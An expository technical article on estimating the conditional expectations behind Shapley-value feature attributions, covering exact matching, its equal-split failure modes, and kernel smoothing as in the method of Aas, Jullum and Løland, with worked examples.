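# Estimating conditional expectations for Shapley-value feature attribution, and the error that smoothing adds

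## What does a Shapley attribution compute, and where do conditional expectations enter?

Shapley-value feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the input features, giving each a positive or negative share. The rule comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to split a group's earnings among its members. The conditional version of the method uses the model's mean output over all inputs that share certain feature values. Few real datasets allow these averages to be computed directly, so practitioners estimate them from rows whose values are only similar, and the attributions change with the estimation method.

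Let $f$ be a trained model with $d$ features, and let $x^\ast$ be the explained point, the input whose prediction we want to explain. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) uses the example of a model that predicts the probability that a person will crash their car. The prediction for person A is $f(x^\ast)$, and the average prediction over everyone with a driving licence is $E[f(X)]$, where $X$ is an input drawn at random from that population. A Shapley attribution divides the difference, $f(x^\ast) - E[f(X)]$, among the features. If the average is 3% and person A's prediction is 11%, the attribution divides eight percentage points among age, mileage, type of car and the model's other features. Some features may get a negative share, but the shares must sum to eight points.

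### The formula and its four properties

Dividing the gap requires some notion of what the model would predict if only part of the input were known. A coalition $S$ is a subset of the features, which count as known and keep the explained point's values, while the rest count as unknown. A value function $v(S)$ assigns a number to every coalition. Its two ends are easy: with nothing known, $v(\varnothing) = E[f(X)]$, and with everything known, the value is $f(x^\ast)$. Feature $j$'s contribution to a coalition is $v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)$, the change when $j$ becomes known as well. That change usually depends on what was known already, so the Shapley value is a weighted average over all the coalitions that lack $j$:

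$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $D$ is the full set of features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. If the features become known one at a time, with all $d!$ orders equally likely, the weight on $S$ is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$. With three features, $j$ comes first in two of the six orders and last in two, so the empty coalition and the pair of other features each get weight 1/3. In the remaining two orders, $j$ comes second, once after each of the other features, so the two single-feature coalitions get 1/6 each.

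This average is used because no other rule has all four of the following properties. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the whole gap, $\sum_j \phi_j = f(x^\ast) - E[f(X)]$. Symmetry means that two features get equal shares if they make the same contribution to every coalition without either of them. The dummy property means that a feature gets a share of zero if its contribution to every coalition is zero. Linearity means that if one value function is the sum of two others, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs, and multiplying a value function by a constant multiplies the shares by the same constant. (A random forest averages many decision trees, so linearity lets an analyst explain the trees separately and average the results.) Lundberg and Lee (2017) reached the same formula from a slightly different list of properties in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*,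 which introduced the widely used SHAP method. Their main requirement was consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever else is known, the feature's share must not fall.

With two features there are only four coalitions, and each share is a plain average of two differences. Writing $v(1)$ for the coalition that holds feature 1 alone, and so on:

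$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\,[v(1) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac12\,[v(1,2) - v(2)]$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\,[v(2) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac12\,[v(1,2) - v(1)]$$

The first bracket in $\phi_1$ is what feature 1 adds when it comes first, and the second is what it adds when feature 2 is already known.

### What to predict when features are missing

None of this settles $v(S)$ for the coalitions between the empty one and the full one. Most models cannot run on an input with blanks in it, so somebody has to decide what goes in the blanks. The conditional version of the value function is

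$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x^\ast_S]$$

$v(S)$ is the model's average output over the part of the population that shares the explained point's values on $S$. If person A is 20 years old and $S$ contains only age, $v(S)$ is the mean predicted crash probability among 20-year-olds, with whatever cars and mileages they actually have. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values this way. Aas and colleagues justify the choice by noting that the conditional mean has the smallest expected squared error of all guesses at $f(x^\ast)$ based on the known features alone. Attributions computed from this $v(S)$ are called conditional Shapley values.

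The marginal version draws the unknown features without regard to the known ones. With $\bar S$ for the features outside $S$,

$$v(S) = E[f(x^\ast_S,\, X_{\bar S})]$$

For the age coalition, this means setting every driver's age to 20, even for pensioners, and averaging the predictions. The result is a marginal Shapley value, which some authors call interventional. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP's target by conditional expectations, but assumed independent features as a shortcut for computing it, which gives the marginal version. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice in a Shapley attribution. They note that the conditional and marginal versions agree only when the features are mutually independent. Researchers still disagree about which is the right target.

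### Two correlated features

The smallest case that shows the difference is a linear model, $f(x) = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$, whose two features each follow a standard normal distribution and have correlation $\rho$. Both means are zero, so $v(\varnothing) = 0$. Write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the explained point's values. For normal features of this kind, the expected value of feature 2 given feature 1 is $\rho x_1$, and the other way round it is $\rho x_2$. The conditional value function is therefore

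$$v(1) = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 \rho x_1, \qquad v(2) = \beta_2 x_2 + \beta_1 \rho x_2, \qquad v(1,2) = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$$

Putting these into the two-feature formula gives

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \tfrac12 \rho\,(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2), \qquad \phi_2 = \beta_2 x_2 + \tfrac12 \rho\,(\beta_1 x_2 - \beta_2 x_1)$$

In the marginal version, the unknown feature stays at its mean of zero whatever value the known one takes, so $v(1) = \beta_1 x_1$ and $v(2) = \beta_2 x_2$, which gives the shares $\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1$ and $\phi_2 = \beta_2 x_2$. The conditional shares equal the marginal ones plus a transfer from one feature to the other. The transfer cancels in the sum, as efficiency requires.

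Its size depends on the explained point as well as on the correlation. Take $\beta_1 = 2$, $\beta_2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.8$:

| Explained point | Prediction | Marginal shares | Conditional shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 and 1 | 1.6 and 1.4 |
| (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2 and 0.5 | 2 and 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 2 and −1 | 3.2 and −2.2 |

At (1, 0.5) the transfer happens to be zero, even though the features are strongly correlated. At (1, −1) it is large, because the features have opposite signs despite their positive correlation. Given only that $x_1 = 1$, the expected value of $x_2$ is about 0.8 and the expected prediction is 2.8. Learning that $x_2 = −1$ then lowers the expected prediction by 1.8, whereas the marginal version would count a drop of 1.

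The case $\beta_2 = 0$ is contentious because the model ignores feature 2, yet the conditional version gives it $\tfrac12 \rho \beta_1 x_2$, while the marginal version gives it nothing. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) uses the same example, $f(X_1, X_2) = X_1$, and describes the conditional share of the unused feature as non-zero at any point. That is slightly too strong, because in the normal case the share is zero when $x_2$ is at its mean. A non-zero share for an unused feature does not violate the dummy property. As Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, the properties hold relative to the value function and should not be confused with similar-sounding properties of the model. Feature 2 is not a dummy here, because knowing it alone changes the expected prediction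 from zero to $\rho \beta_1 x_2$. Chen and colleagues cite a real example, a mortality model that does not take body mass index as an input. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index high importance, because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model does use.

As $\rho$ approaches 1, the two features become copies of each other and both conditional shares approach $\tfrac12(\beta_1 + \beta_2)x_1$, so the split becomes even whatever the individual coefficients are. An even split is sensible for measuring what each feature's value reveals about the prediction, but misleading for identifying which inputs enter the model's calculation.

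van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, derive the same two-feature formula for a gene that influences a disease state, and they also show how far apart the two versions can lie when the model is not linear. They simulated an outcome that depends on a gene directly and on the square of the disease state, with the gene and the disease state correlated at about 0.82. Here they divided up the model's explained variance (an R² of 0.88) instead of a single prediction. The marginal version credited the gene with 0.11 and the disease state with 0.66. The conditional version credited them with 0.25 and 0.50, so that the gene went from a sixth of the disease state's importance to half of it.

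For linear models with more than two normal features there is still an exact answer. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, write it (for a model with a single output) as

$$\phi_j = \beta^\top M_j(\Sigma)\,(x^\ast - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ holds the feature means and $\Sigma$ their covariances. The matrix $M_j(\Sigma)$ is a sum over coalitions, with the Shapley weights, of the change in the best linear prediction of all the features when $j$ joins the known ones. With two standard normal features it reduces to the formula above. With more, each share can depend on every coordinate of the explained point. When the features are independent, all of that collapses to $\phi_j = \beta_j(x^\ast_j - \mu_j)$. These closed forms are valuable mainly as a yardstick, because they are among the few settings where an estimator's output can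 be compared with the truth.

### Hybrid points

To compute a marginal average from data, a program takes a row, replaces its values on $S$ with those of the explained point, and runs the model on the resulting hybrid point. Suppose the explained point is a 20-year-old loan applicant, the coalition $S$ is age alone, and the row describes a 47-year-old with 25 years of work experience. The hybrid point is then a 20-year-old with 25 years of work experience. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives a similar example from census data, in which someone known to be "never married" is assigned the relationship value "husband".

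Inputs like these are off-distribution points, which the process behind the data would rarely or never produce. In a driving example from Faculty's *Why you should care about on-manifold explanations*, a 20-year-old with 12 years of driving experience is unlikely and one with 21 years is impossible. The same problem arises with smooth distributions, which have no sharp line between possible and impossible inputs. Suppose two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.9 and the explained point has $x_1 = 2$. Real inputs with that first value have a second value centred on 1.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. The marginal version draws $x_2$ from a distribution centred on zero, so an ordinary draw of $x_2 = 0$ creates a hybrid point more than four standard deviations from that centre of 1.8.

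Whether this does harm depends on the model. A linear model continues in a straight line, but a flexible model has had no training examples in those regions, so its output there may be close to arbitrary. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) demonstrates the problem on an outlier detector, using 10,000 synthetic points with 20 features each. Normal points in that dataset come in two groups, one with every feature near 0 and the other with every feature near 1, so a hybrid of two normal points can mix zeros and ones and resemble an outlier. The detector's outputs on hybrid points followed a very different distribution from its outputs on real data, whereas the outputs used in the conditional calculation agreed with those on real data. For a test outlier whose correct explanation was known, the conditional attribution gave the five largest shares to the right five features,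 while the marginal explanations in the experiment were often wrong.

The conditional version avoids off-distribution points by definition, because it fills in the missing features only with values that occur together with the known ones. Using it requires finding out which values those are.

### Many coalitions, each with its own average

Shapley values are hard to compute for two separate reasons, and Chen and colleagues organise their survey of 24 algorithms around this distinction. First, there are $2^d$ coalitions to combine. Ten features give 1,024 coalitions, about the most that Aas and colleagues consider tractable for exact computation. The mortgage-default model they also study has 28 features, which give about 268 million. Second, each $v(S)$ is itself an unknown expectation.

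KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, deals with the number of coalitions by turning the problem into a regression. Each coalition is one observation. The response is $v(S)$, and the predictors are $d$ zeros and ones that record which features belong to $S$. A weighted least-squares fit of $\phi_0 + \sum_{j \in S} \phi_j$ to these values returns exactly the Shapley values as its coefficients, provided each coalition has the weight

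$$k(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the fit must match $v$ exactly on both, which guarantees efficiency. The other weights are very uneven. With ten features, a coalition of one gets 0.1 and a coalition of five gets about 0.0014. A program can therefore sample coalitions in proportion to their weights, evaluate $v$ only on the sample, and still approximate the Shapley values closely. In benchmarks by Chen and colleagues, a variant that pairs each sampled coalition with its complement converged fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 features, though other samplers did better on one with 280.

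The "kernel" in KernelSHAP is this formula for weighting coalitions. It does not depend on the distance between data rows, unlike the smoothing kernels used to estimate conditional expectations, which give rows less weight the further they lie from the explained point. A method can use both kinds of kernel at once.

The original KernelSHAP estimates each $v(S)$ by averaging the model's output over hybrid points, which makes its attributions marginal. Aas and colleagues observe that the method assumes independence only at this step, so one can keep the regression and substitute a better estimate of the conditional expectation. The marginal average needs only a random sample of rows, and it is unbiased at any sample size. The conditional expectation is harder to estimate because it requires the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones, separately for every coalition, at the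 explained point's values.

Any error in estimating $v$ carries over into the attributions. In the two-feature formula, an estimate of $v(1)$ that is too high by $e$ adds $e/2$ to $\phi_1$ and subtracts $e/2$ from $\phi_2$. *RelShap* (2026) gives an example with the model $\alpha X_1 + \beta X_2$, where the second feature has mean 2.5 and is fully determined by the first. Using the mean instead of the value $b$ that the first feature implies puts $v(1)$ off by $\beta(b - 2.5)$, and half of that error is assigned to the wrong feature. The total is still correct, because efficiency only requires $v$ to be right for the empty and full feature sets. Attributions that add up to the prediction are therefore no evidence that the individual shares are right.

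## Why does averaging the matching rows of a dataset fail?

The most direct way to estimate $E[f(X) \mid X_S = x^\ast_S]$ is to find the data rows that share the explained point's values on $S$ and average the model's outputs on them. If person A is 20 and drives a van, the estimate for the coalition of age and type of car is the mean predicted crash probability among the 20-year-old van drivers in the dataset. Let $T_S$ be the set of rows $x^{(i)}$ that agree with $x^\ast$ on every feature in $S$. The exact-match estimator is

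$$\hat v(S) = \frac{1}{|T_S|}\sum_{i \in T_S} f(x^{(i)})$$

Every row matches the empty coalition, so $\hat v(\varnothing)$ is the model's mean output over the whole dataset, written $\bar f$ below.

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an algorithm that computes Shapley values by averaging matching rows. It adds the features in a random order and, after each one, deletes the rows that differ from the explained point on that feature. A feature's attribution is the resulting change in the model's mean output over the remaining rows, averaged over many orders. A row that differs on one feature can't match any larger set containing that feature, so the algorithm doesn't need to search the whole dataset for each coalition. For categorical features, *shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package for conditional Shapley values, estimates conditional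 probabilities by counting how often each combination of values occurs. Weighting the model's outputs by these probabilities gives the same result as averaging the matching rows.

Averaging the matching rows works when the data are discrete and plentiful. If the explained point's values on $S$ have probability $p_S$, then $n$ independent rows contain about $n p_S$ matches. Each match is a random draw from the subpopulation whose mean model output is $v(S)$, so the average converges to $v(S)$ by the law of large numbers. Its typical error is about $\sigma_S/\sqrt{n p_S}$, where $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of the model's output in that subpopulation. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution and never runs the model on an off-distribution point. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) calls exact matching optimal but not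 applicable in practice.

All this requires $p_S$ to be above zero. For a continuous feature it is zero, so no second row will have exactly the same value, however large the dataset. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, write without qualification that the estimator converges to the true conditional expectation as the data grow, but this is true only for discrete features. Real measurements are rounded and therefore discrete, but the rounding is often so fine that too few rows match. Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet, where the only match may be the person whose prediction is being explained.

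### How quickly the matches run out

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 rows and ten independent features, each with ten equally likely values. One known feature leaves about 1,000 matching rows, two leave 100, three leave 10 and four leave 1. With five or more, the expected number is below one, and 638 of the 1,024 coalitions have at least five features. More data helps slowly, since each additional known feature requires ten times as many rows to keep the same number of matches.

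Matching rows run out more slowly when features are correlated, but still quickly. In *What makes you unique?*, Seiler, Mase and Owen (2021) studied the zip code, race, party, gender and age of 7.5 million registered voters in North Carolina. They scored each feature by how many times disclosing it halves the set of matching voters, averaged over voters and over the orders in which the features become known. Zip code scored 8.6 halvings, age 5.4, and the other three between 1.2 and 1.5 each. The total of about 17.8 halvings reduces 7.5 million voters to about 32 in a typical case. A sixth feature as informative as age would leave the typical voter with no match but themselves. Sorting ages into ten-year groups raises the 32 to about 240.

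Medical datasets are usually far smaller. Sundararajan and Najmi worked with a standard one that has 442 diabetes patients and ten features: age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood serum measurements, S1 to S6. Microsoft, which hosts a copy, lists the number of distinct values for each feature:

| Feature | Distinct values | Average patients per value |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 221 |
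| Age | 58 | 7.6 |
| Body mass index | 163 | 2.7 |
| S5 | 184 | 2.4 |
| S2 | 302 | 1.5 |

Any coalition that contains S2 will typically match only one or two patients, and one of those is the patient whose prediction needs explaining.

### Equal shares for every feature

Sundararajan and Najmi work out the extreme case. Suppose that the explained point is itself a row of the dataset and that no other row shares any of its values. Then $T_S$ contains only $x^\ast$ for every non-empty $S$, and $\hat v(S) = f(x^\ast)$. In the Shapley formula, the difference $\hat v(S \cup \{j\}) - \hat v(S)$ is zero for every non-empty $S$. Only the empty coalition is left, with weight $0!\,(d-1)!/d! = 1/d$, so

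$$\hat\phi_j = \frac{f(x^\ast) - \bar f}{d}$$

In each order, the first feature to become known gets the whole gap between the prediction at $x^\ast$ and the model's mean output, and the rest get nothing. Every feature comes first equally often, so all features get equal shares. The attributions therefore depend on the model only through this gap. If a model with ten features ignored nine of them, each of those nine would still get a tenth of the gap.

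A milder form of the error occurs whenever the explained point is among the rows. If $m$ other rows match on $S$, then $\hat v(S)$ averages $m + 1$ outputs, one of which is $f(x^\ast)$. On average it misses $v(S)$ by

$$\frac{f(x^\ast) - v(S)}{m+1}$$

If nine other rows match, the estimate lies a tenth of the way from the true conditional expectation to $f(x^\ast)$, and if only one other row matches, it lies halfway. As more features become known, the estimates approach the prediction too early, and a feature gets credit for singling out the row even if it carries no information about the model's output.

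An equal split is not always an error, though. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with two features, $T$ and $B$, and the model $f = B^2$. The pair $(T, B)$ is (5, 5) with a tiny probability, and otherwise (1, 1) or (1, 2) with equal probability. The mean output is then about 2.5, the prediction at (5, 5) is 25, and each feature gets 11.25, although the model never uses $T$. More data would not change this, because $T = 5$ occurs only with $B = 5$ in the population. Knowing that $T = 5$ therefore determines the prediction, and $T$ gets half the credit under the conditional definition. The estimate is accurate even if one objects to that definition. Exact matching goes wrong when the sample contains an association that the population lacks.

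### One extreme value, half the credit

Zhao and colleagues construct such a case. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = 10x_2$, and the two features are independent standard normals. The dataset has 100 rows, including an outlier at (5, 1), and the task is to explain the prediction there, which is 10. The exact-match estimates are

$$\hat v(\varnothing) \approx 0, \qquad \hat v(1) = 10, \qquad \hat v(2) = 10$$

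The second of these is 10 because the outlier is the only row with $x_1 = 5$, so the average contains nothing else. With $v(1,2) = 10$, the two-feature formula gives

$$\hat\phi_1 = \tfrac12(10 - 0) + \tfrac12(10 - 10) = 5$$

The model ignores feature 1, which is also independent of feature 2, so the correct values of $v(1)$ and feature 1's share are both 0. The estimation error of 10 in $v(1)$ causes an attribution error of 5, which Zhao and colleagues call observation bias. Feature 2 gets 5 when it should get 10.

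The estimate $\hat v(2)$ also averages very few rows, perhaps one, but it is exactly right because the model's output is 10 whenever $x_2 = 1$. Having few matching rows causes error only if the model's output can vary among rows that match.

The example would work without an outlier. Values drawn from a normal distribution practically never repeat, so exact matching would give feature 1 about half the credit at every row. If the values were rounded to one decimal place, common values would have a few matches each, but the row with $x_1 = 5$ would still match only itself. Exact matching can therefore fail at rare values even when the data are coarse enough for it to work elsewhere.

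One column of unique values is enough to distort the shares of all the other features. Seiler and colleagues analyse what happens when a dataset with $d$ features gains such a column, for example a row number. Once the row number is known, only one row matches, so every feature added after it contributes nothing. They derive the result for their measure of identifiability, but the argument also applies to exact matching. Suppose feature $j$ joins a coalition of $s$ features. The row number can enter the order at $d + 1$ places, and $d - s$ of them come after $j$, so the weight of that contribution is multiplied by $(d-s)/(d+1)$, which averages one half over coalition sizes. An account number that the model does not take as input could thus remove about half the credit from the features that matter. In the outlier example, $d$ is 1 and $x_1 = 5$ acts as the row number.

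### When the explained point is not in the data

Often the explained point is new, such as a loan applicant who is not in the training data. Then $f(x^\ast)$ is not among the averaged outputs and cannot pull the estimate towards itself, so the estimate is unbiased as long as at least one row matches, though it may be very noisy. If no row matches, the estimator divides zero by zero and $\hat v(S)$ is undefined. In the example with 10,000 rows, this happens about 90% of the time for a coalition of five features. Only the full coalition needs no matching row, because the program can run the model on $x^\ast$ directly.

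Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, avoid empty sets by assuming that the explained point is in the dataset, even if the model did not train on it. Their method averages the outputs of rows that are similar to the explained point, which is the same as the exact-match estimator if "similar" means identical. They accept that some averages will use very few rows, and prefer this to running the model on extreme or impossible inputs. That is a fair reason to avoid hybrid points, but averages over so few rows are again pulled towards $f(x^\ast)$.

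For categorical data, the *shapr* package adds any explained point that is missing from the training data to the frequency table, with a default count of 0.001 rows (*R/approach_categorical.R*). The true count is zero, but according to comments in that file, a zero causes an error later in the computation. If even one training row matches the explained point on $S$, the added point has almost no influence. If none does, and the program is explaining only this one point, the added point has all the weight and $\hat v(S) = f(x^\ast)$.

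Another possibility is to fall back on the overall mean when nothing matches. In the extreme case, neither choice helps. Suppose that none of the explained point's values occurs in the data, and that the program assigns the same number $c$ to every coalition without a match. In each order, the first feature gets $c - \bar f$, the last gets $f(x^\ast) - c$, and those in between get nothing. Every feature comes first in $1/d$ of the orders and last in $1/d$ of them, so its share is

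$$\frac{(c - \bar f) + (f(x^\ast) - c)}{d} = \frac{f(x^\ast) - \bar f}{d}$$

The $c$ cancels, and the result is again the equal split.

### The diabetes experiment

Sundararajan and Najmi tested exact matching on a model that predicts how far a patient's diabetes will progress in a year. They trained it on three quarters of the patients with the Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. The model kept three of the ten features, with coefficients of 399 for body mass index, 291 for S5 and 4.9 for blood pressure, and explained 35% of the variance.

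Exact matching gave different features different attributions, but adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made the attributions identical. Sundararajan and Najmi state this without plotting it, and it follows from their equal-split result because the noise makes every value unique. A patient whose prediction is 50 points above the mean would get 5 points for body mass index and 5 for sex, even though the model ignores sex. This can happen even when the noise is too small to change any prediction noticeably. The original differences between the features' attributions therefore depended partly on rounding, and recording S2 less precisely could have changed the attributions without any change in the patients or the model.

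Sundararajan and Najmi then relaxed the matching rule. A row now counted as a match if it was within 0.1 standard deviations of the explained point on every known feature in one version, and within 0.2 in another. For 20 patients, they compared both versions with exact matching and with baseline Shapley values, which fill in the unknown features from one reference input, here the average patient. For a linear model, this reference gives the same result as the marginal version. The baseline attributions were very different from the other three sets. The conditional estimates gave non-zero shares to the seven features that the model ignores, which can happen when features are correlated. But the shares also changed with the amount of smoothing, and they single out S2, one of the seven, as an example.

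By a rough count, the width greatly affects how many patients match. If a feature is roughly normal and the patient is near its average, about 8% of patients lie within 0.1 standard deviations and 16% within 0.2, which is 26 or 52 of the roughly 330 patients in the training data. With three known features, treated as independent, the expected number falls to 0.2 or 1.3. The real features are correlated, so the true counts are probably higher, but for many coalitions even the wider rule must leave very few patients to average.

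Linearity holds for conditional Shapley values, but only if every part of a model is explained over the same set of features. Sundararajan and Najmi also explained a random forest of two small trees. One tree used body mass index, S5 and S6, and the other used only body mass index and S5. When they explained each tree over its own features and averaged the results, they did not get the forest's attributions. The average matched once they counted S6 as a feature of both trees.

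Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that it is unclear how much smoothing to use, and they recommend baseline Shapley values instead. They also prefer the baseline method because they object to giving credit to features the model doesn't use, an objection that would apply even with unlimited data. The experiment shows that the two smoothing widths give different results, but it doesn't show which is more accurate, since nobody knows the true conditional expectations for these patients.

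## How does kernel weighting replace exact matching?

Sundararajan and Najmi relaxed exact matching by counting every row within a fixed width of the explained point as a full match. If the width is 0.1 standard deviations, a patient 0.099 away counts as much as an identical one, but a patient 0.101 away doesn't count at all. A smoothing kernel instead reduces the weight gradually as distance increases.

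The standard estimator of this kind dates from 1964, when Èlizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson each proposed it as a way to estimate the mean of one variable at a given value of another. For data pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, the Nadaraya–Watson estimate of $E[Y \mid X = x]$ is a weighted average of the $y_i$:

$$\hat m(x) = \frac{\sum_i K\bigl((x - x_i)/h\bigr)\,y_i}{\sum_i K\bigl((x - x_i)/h\bigr)}$$

Here $K$ is the smoothing kernel and $h$ is the bandwidth. With the Gaussian kernel, $K(u) = e^{-u^2/2}$, a row at distance $h$ gets 61% of the weight of an exact match, a row at $2h$ gets 14%, and a row at $3h$ gets 1%. A kernel that equals 1 up to some distance and 0 beyond it gives the fixed-width rule, which becomes exact matching as that distance shrinks to zero.

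*Capital allocation for credit portfolios with kernel estimators* derives the formula from a thought experiment. Suppose we draw one data pair at random and add noise with the kernel's shape and spread $h$ to its $x$ value. The Nadaraya–Watson estimate at $x$ is the exact expectation of $y$ given that the noisy value equals $x$, and each row's weight is the probability that the noisy value came from that row. Smoothing is therefore exact conditioning on noisy $x$ values instead of the original ones.

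### The method of Aas, Jullum and Løland

Aas and colleagues apply this idea to Shapley values. For each coalition $S$, their empirical method first measures how far every training row lies from the explained point on the known features:

$$D_S(x^\ast, x^{(i)}) = \sqrt{\frac{(x^\ast_S - x^{(i)}_S)^\top\, \Sigma_S^{-1}\, (x^\ast_S - x^{(i)}_S)}{|S|}}$$

$\Sigma_S$ is the sample covariance matrix of the known features. Without the division by $|S|$, this is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures differences in units of standard deviation and accounts for correlation between features. With one known feature, it is the absolute difference between the row's value and the explained point's value, divided by the feature's standard deviation. If two known features have a strong positive correlation, a row that is above the explained point on one and below it on the other counts as further away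 than a row that is above it on both by the same amounts.

A Gaussian kernel with bandwidth $\sigma$ then turns each distance into a weight:

$$w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{D_S(x^\ast, x^{(i)})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Most rows usually have weights close to zero, and running the model for them would waste time. The method therefore sorts the rows by weight and keeps only the top $K$, where $K$ is the smallest number of rows whose combined weight exceeds a share $\eta$ of the total, for instance 0.9. Aas and colleagues suggest a cap of, for example, 5,000 rows in case $K$ is still too large. The estimate is the weighted average over the rows that remain:

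$$\hat v(S) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{[k]}\, f\bigl(x^\ast_S,\, x^{[k]}_{\bar S}\bigr)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{[k]}}$$

The superscript $[k]$ marks the row with the $k$th largest weight. As in KernelSHAP, the model runs on hybrid points. Aas and colleagues note that one could instead draw rows at random with probabilities proportional to their weights and take an unweighted average. They prefer the weighted average because it uses each row only once. The estimates of $v(S)$ then go into KernelSHAP's regression.

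The *shapr* package implements the method, with defaults of $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.95$ and options for choosing $\sigma$ from the data (Jullum and Olsen, *setup_approach* documentation page, 2025).

### Why the kernel widens as more features become known

Between two rows drawn at random, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages $2|S|$, so without the division every row would seem to recede as the coalition grew. Dividing by $|S|$ keeps the average at 2. It also changes what the bandwidth means. Let $M$ be the undivided distance. The weight is then

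$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{M^2}{2\sigma^2 |S|}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{M^2}{2(\sigma\sqrt{|S|})^2}\right)$$

which is a Gaussian kernel on $M$ with bandwidth $\sigma\sqrt{|S|}$. If the known features are uncorrelated, $M^2$ is a sum of squared differences, one for each feature, and the weight is a product of one-feature kernels. Each of these has a bandwidth of $\sigma\sqrt{|S|}$ standard deviations. At $\sigma = 0.1$, that is 0.1 with one known feature, 0.2 with four and 0.3 with nine. The method therefore tolerates larger differences on each feature when it has more features to match.

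This slows the loss of nearby rows but doesn't stop it. Take 10,000 rows of independent standard normal features, and an explained point at the mean of every feature. The table gives the expected total weight of the rows at $\sigma = 0.1$, counting an exact match as 1:

| Known features | With the division by $\lvert S\rvert$ | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 995 | 995 |
| 4 | 15 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.00001 |

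With nine known features, the total weight of all 10,000 rows is less than the weight of one exact match. Exact matching would usually find no rows and divide zero by zero, so the user would at least see that the estimate had failed. The kernel estimator still returns a number, because it divides by the total weight, however small. That number depends mostly on the few rows that happen to be closest.

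The error from including the explained point among the rows also persists. The point's distance from itself is zero, so its weight is 1. If it were added to the 10,000 rows in this example, it would have, on average, at least 88% of the weight for a coalition of nine features, and the estimate would be close to $f(x^\ast)$.

### Hybrid points or observed rows

The Nadaraya–Watson formula needs a value $y_i$ for each row, which can be set in two ways. Hybrid-point averaging, which Aas and colleagues use, sets $y_i = f(x^\ast_S, x^{(i)}_{\bar S})$. Observed-row averaging sets $y_i = f(x^{(i)})$, the model's output on the unaltered row. Mase and colleagues use observed rows in their cohort refinement method, with a fixed-width rule instead of a gradual kernel. To explain predictions of survival on the Titanic, they required exact matches on class, sex and family counts, but allowed age and fare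 to differ by up to a tenth of each variable's range.

Both versions estimate the same conditional expectation. If a row agrees with the explained point on every known feature, replacing those features leaves the row unchanged, so the hybrid point is identical to the row. The versions differ only when the match is inexact, which is practically always the case for continuous features.

Hybrid-point averaging relies on a weaker assumption than observed-row averaging. It fixes the known features at their exact values and takes only the unknown features from neighbouring rows, so it works well if the distribution of the unknown features changes little across the neighbourhood. If the known and unknown features are independent, that distribution doesn't change at all, and Aas and colleagues point out that the method then has no bias at any bandwidth. Observed-row averaging also requires the model's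 output to stay nearly constant as the known features vary across the neighbourhood. Suppose the model is $f = 10x_2$ and feature 2 is known. Hybrid points give $10x^\ast_2$ at any bandwidth, which is correct, while observed rows give ten times the neighbours' average $x_2$.

Averaging the model's outputs over observed rows takes fewer model runs than averaging them over hybrid points. The model runs once on each data row, and the same outputs can be reused for every coalition and every explained point. Hybrid points differ for each coalition and each explained point, so they need new runs each time. With ten features there are 1,022 coalitions between the empty and the full one, so averaging over 1,000 hybrid points for each takes about a million model runs to explain one prediction.

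Sometimes only the company that owns a model can run it. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, study COMPAS, a proprietary algorithm that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They could not run the algorithm on hybrid points, but their method needed only its predictions for real defendants, which they had. They could also replace the predictions with the prediction errors to study which features were associated with overestimates of risk.

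They object to hybrid points mainly because the points are off-distribution. They raise the same objection to the method of Aas and colleagues, because its kernel puts weight on combinations of values that nobody has observed. They also cite Slack and colleagues (2020), who showed that an algorithm that makes unfair predictions for real people can appear fair because of its outputs on synthetic inputs.

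Mase and colleagues illustrate the danger in their earlier paper with house prices in Boston. The model predicted a price of $28,380 for one district and $13,430 for an average district. Crime was the most important feature according to baseline Shapley values, with the average district as the reference input, but one of the least important according to the averages over observed rows. They trace the difference to a hybrid point far from any real district, where the predicted price was only $14,170. Their explanation is plausible, but the two methods also estimate different quantities, so some of the difference would probably remain even if the model were reliable everywhere.

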